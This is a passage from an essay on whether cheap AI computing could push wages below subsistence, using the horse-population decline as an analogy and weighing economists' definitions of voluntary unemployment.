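If a server-hour rents for $300 and costs $30 to provide, companies will build more servers, and competition will push the price down towards $30. In the second row, she still has a comparative advantage in claims and somebody will still hire her, but for $2 an hour. Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) makes the general point that comparative advantage ensures people and machines can gain from dividing up the work, but not that a person's share of the gain will pay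 for food and rent.

Horses are the usual example. A horse could still pull a cart after the lorry arrived, and a farmer would have used it at some price. But that price no longer covered its feed and stabling, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

Smith's side has two good replies. Demand for computing may grow as fast as supply, as it has for some years, and keep the price of a server-hour high. People may also want other people to do some jobs, such as teaching small children or performing music, however good the machines are. Pay in those jobs would not depend on what a server costs, but it could still be very low if millions of former office workers competed for them.

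Prices matter too. At $2 an hour, a person earns $16 in an eight-hour day. She can live on that if AI and robots bring the daily cost of food, clothing and housing down to $12, but not if data centres' demand for land and electricity pushes it up to $40.

If they do cost $40 and the market works as Wicksell described, wages fall until everyone who will work for $2 has a job. Someone who stays at home because $16 would barely cover her bus fare and lunch is voluntarily unemployed, if she is unemployed at all, because she is refusing the pay on offer. Lucas would say she could take the best job available, however miserable. She does not meet De Vroey's conditions for involuntary unemployment either, because jobs are not scarce. Even if a minimum wage law stopped employers from offering her the $2 job, Keynes would put her in his voluntary class.

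In ordinary speech, calling someone voluntarily unemployed implies that she could support herself by working but prefers not to. In this case, she could not support herself even if she worked every day. Olsaretti's definition fits the case better because it depends on whether she has an acceptable alternative, and a full-time job that leaves her short of food is not one. Someone with a pension of $200 a day who turns down the same job does so freely. At such wages, whether being out of work is a person's choice depends almost entirely on her other income.
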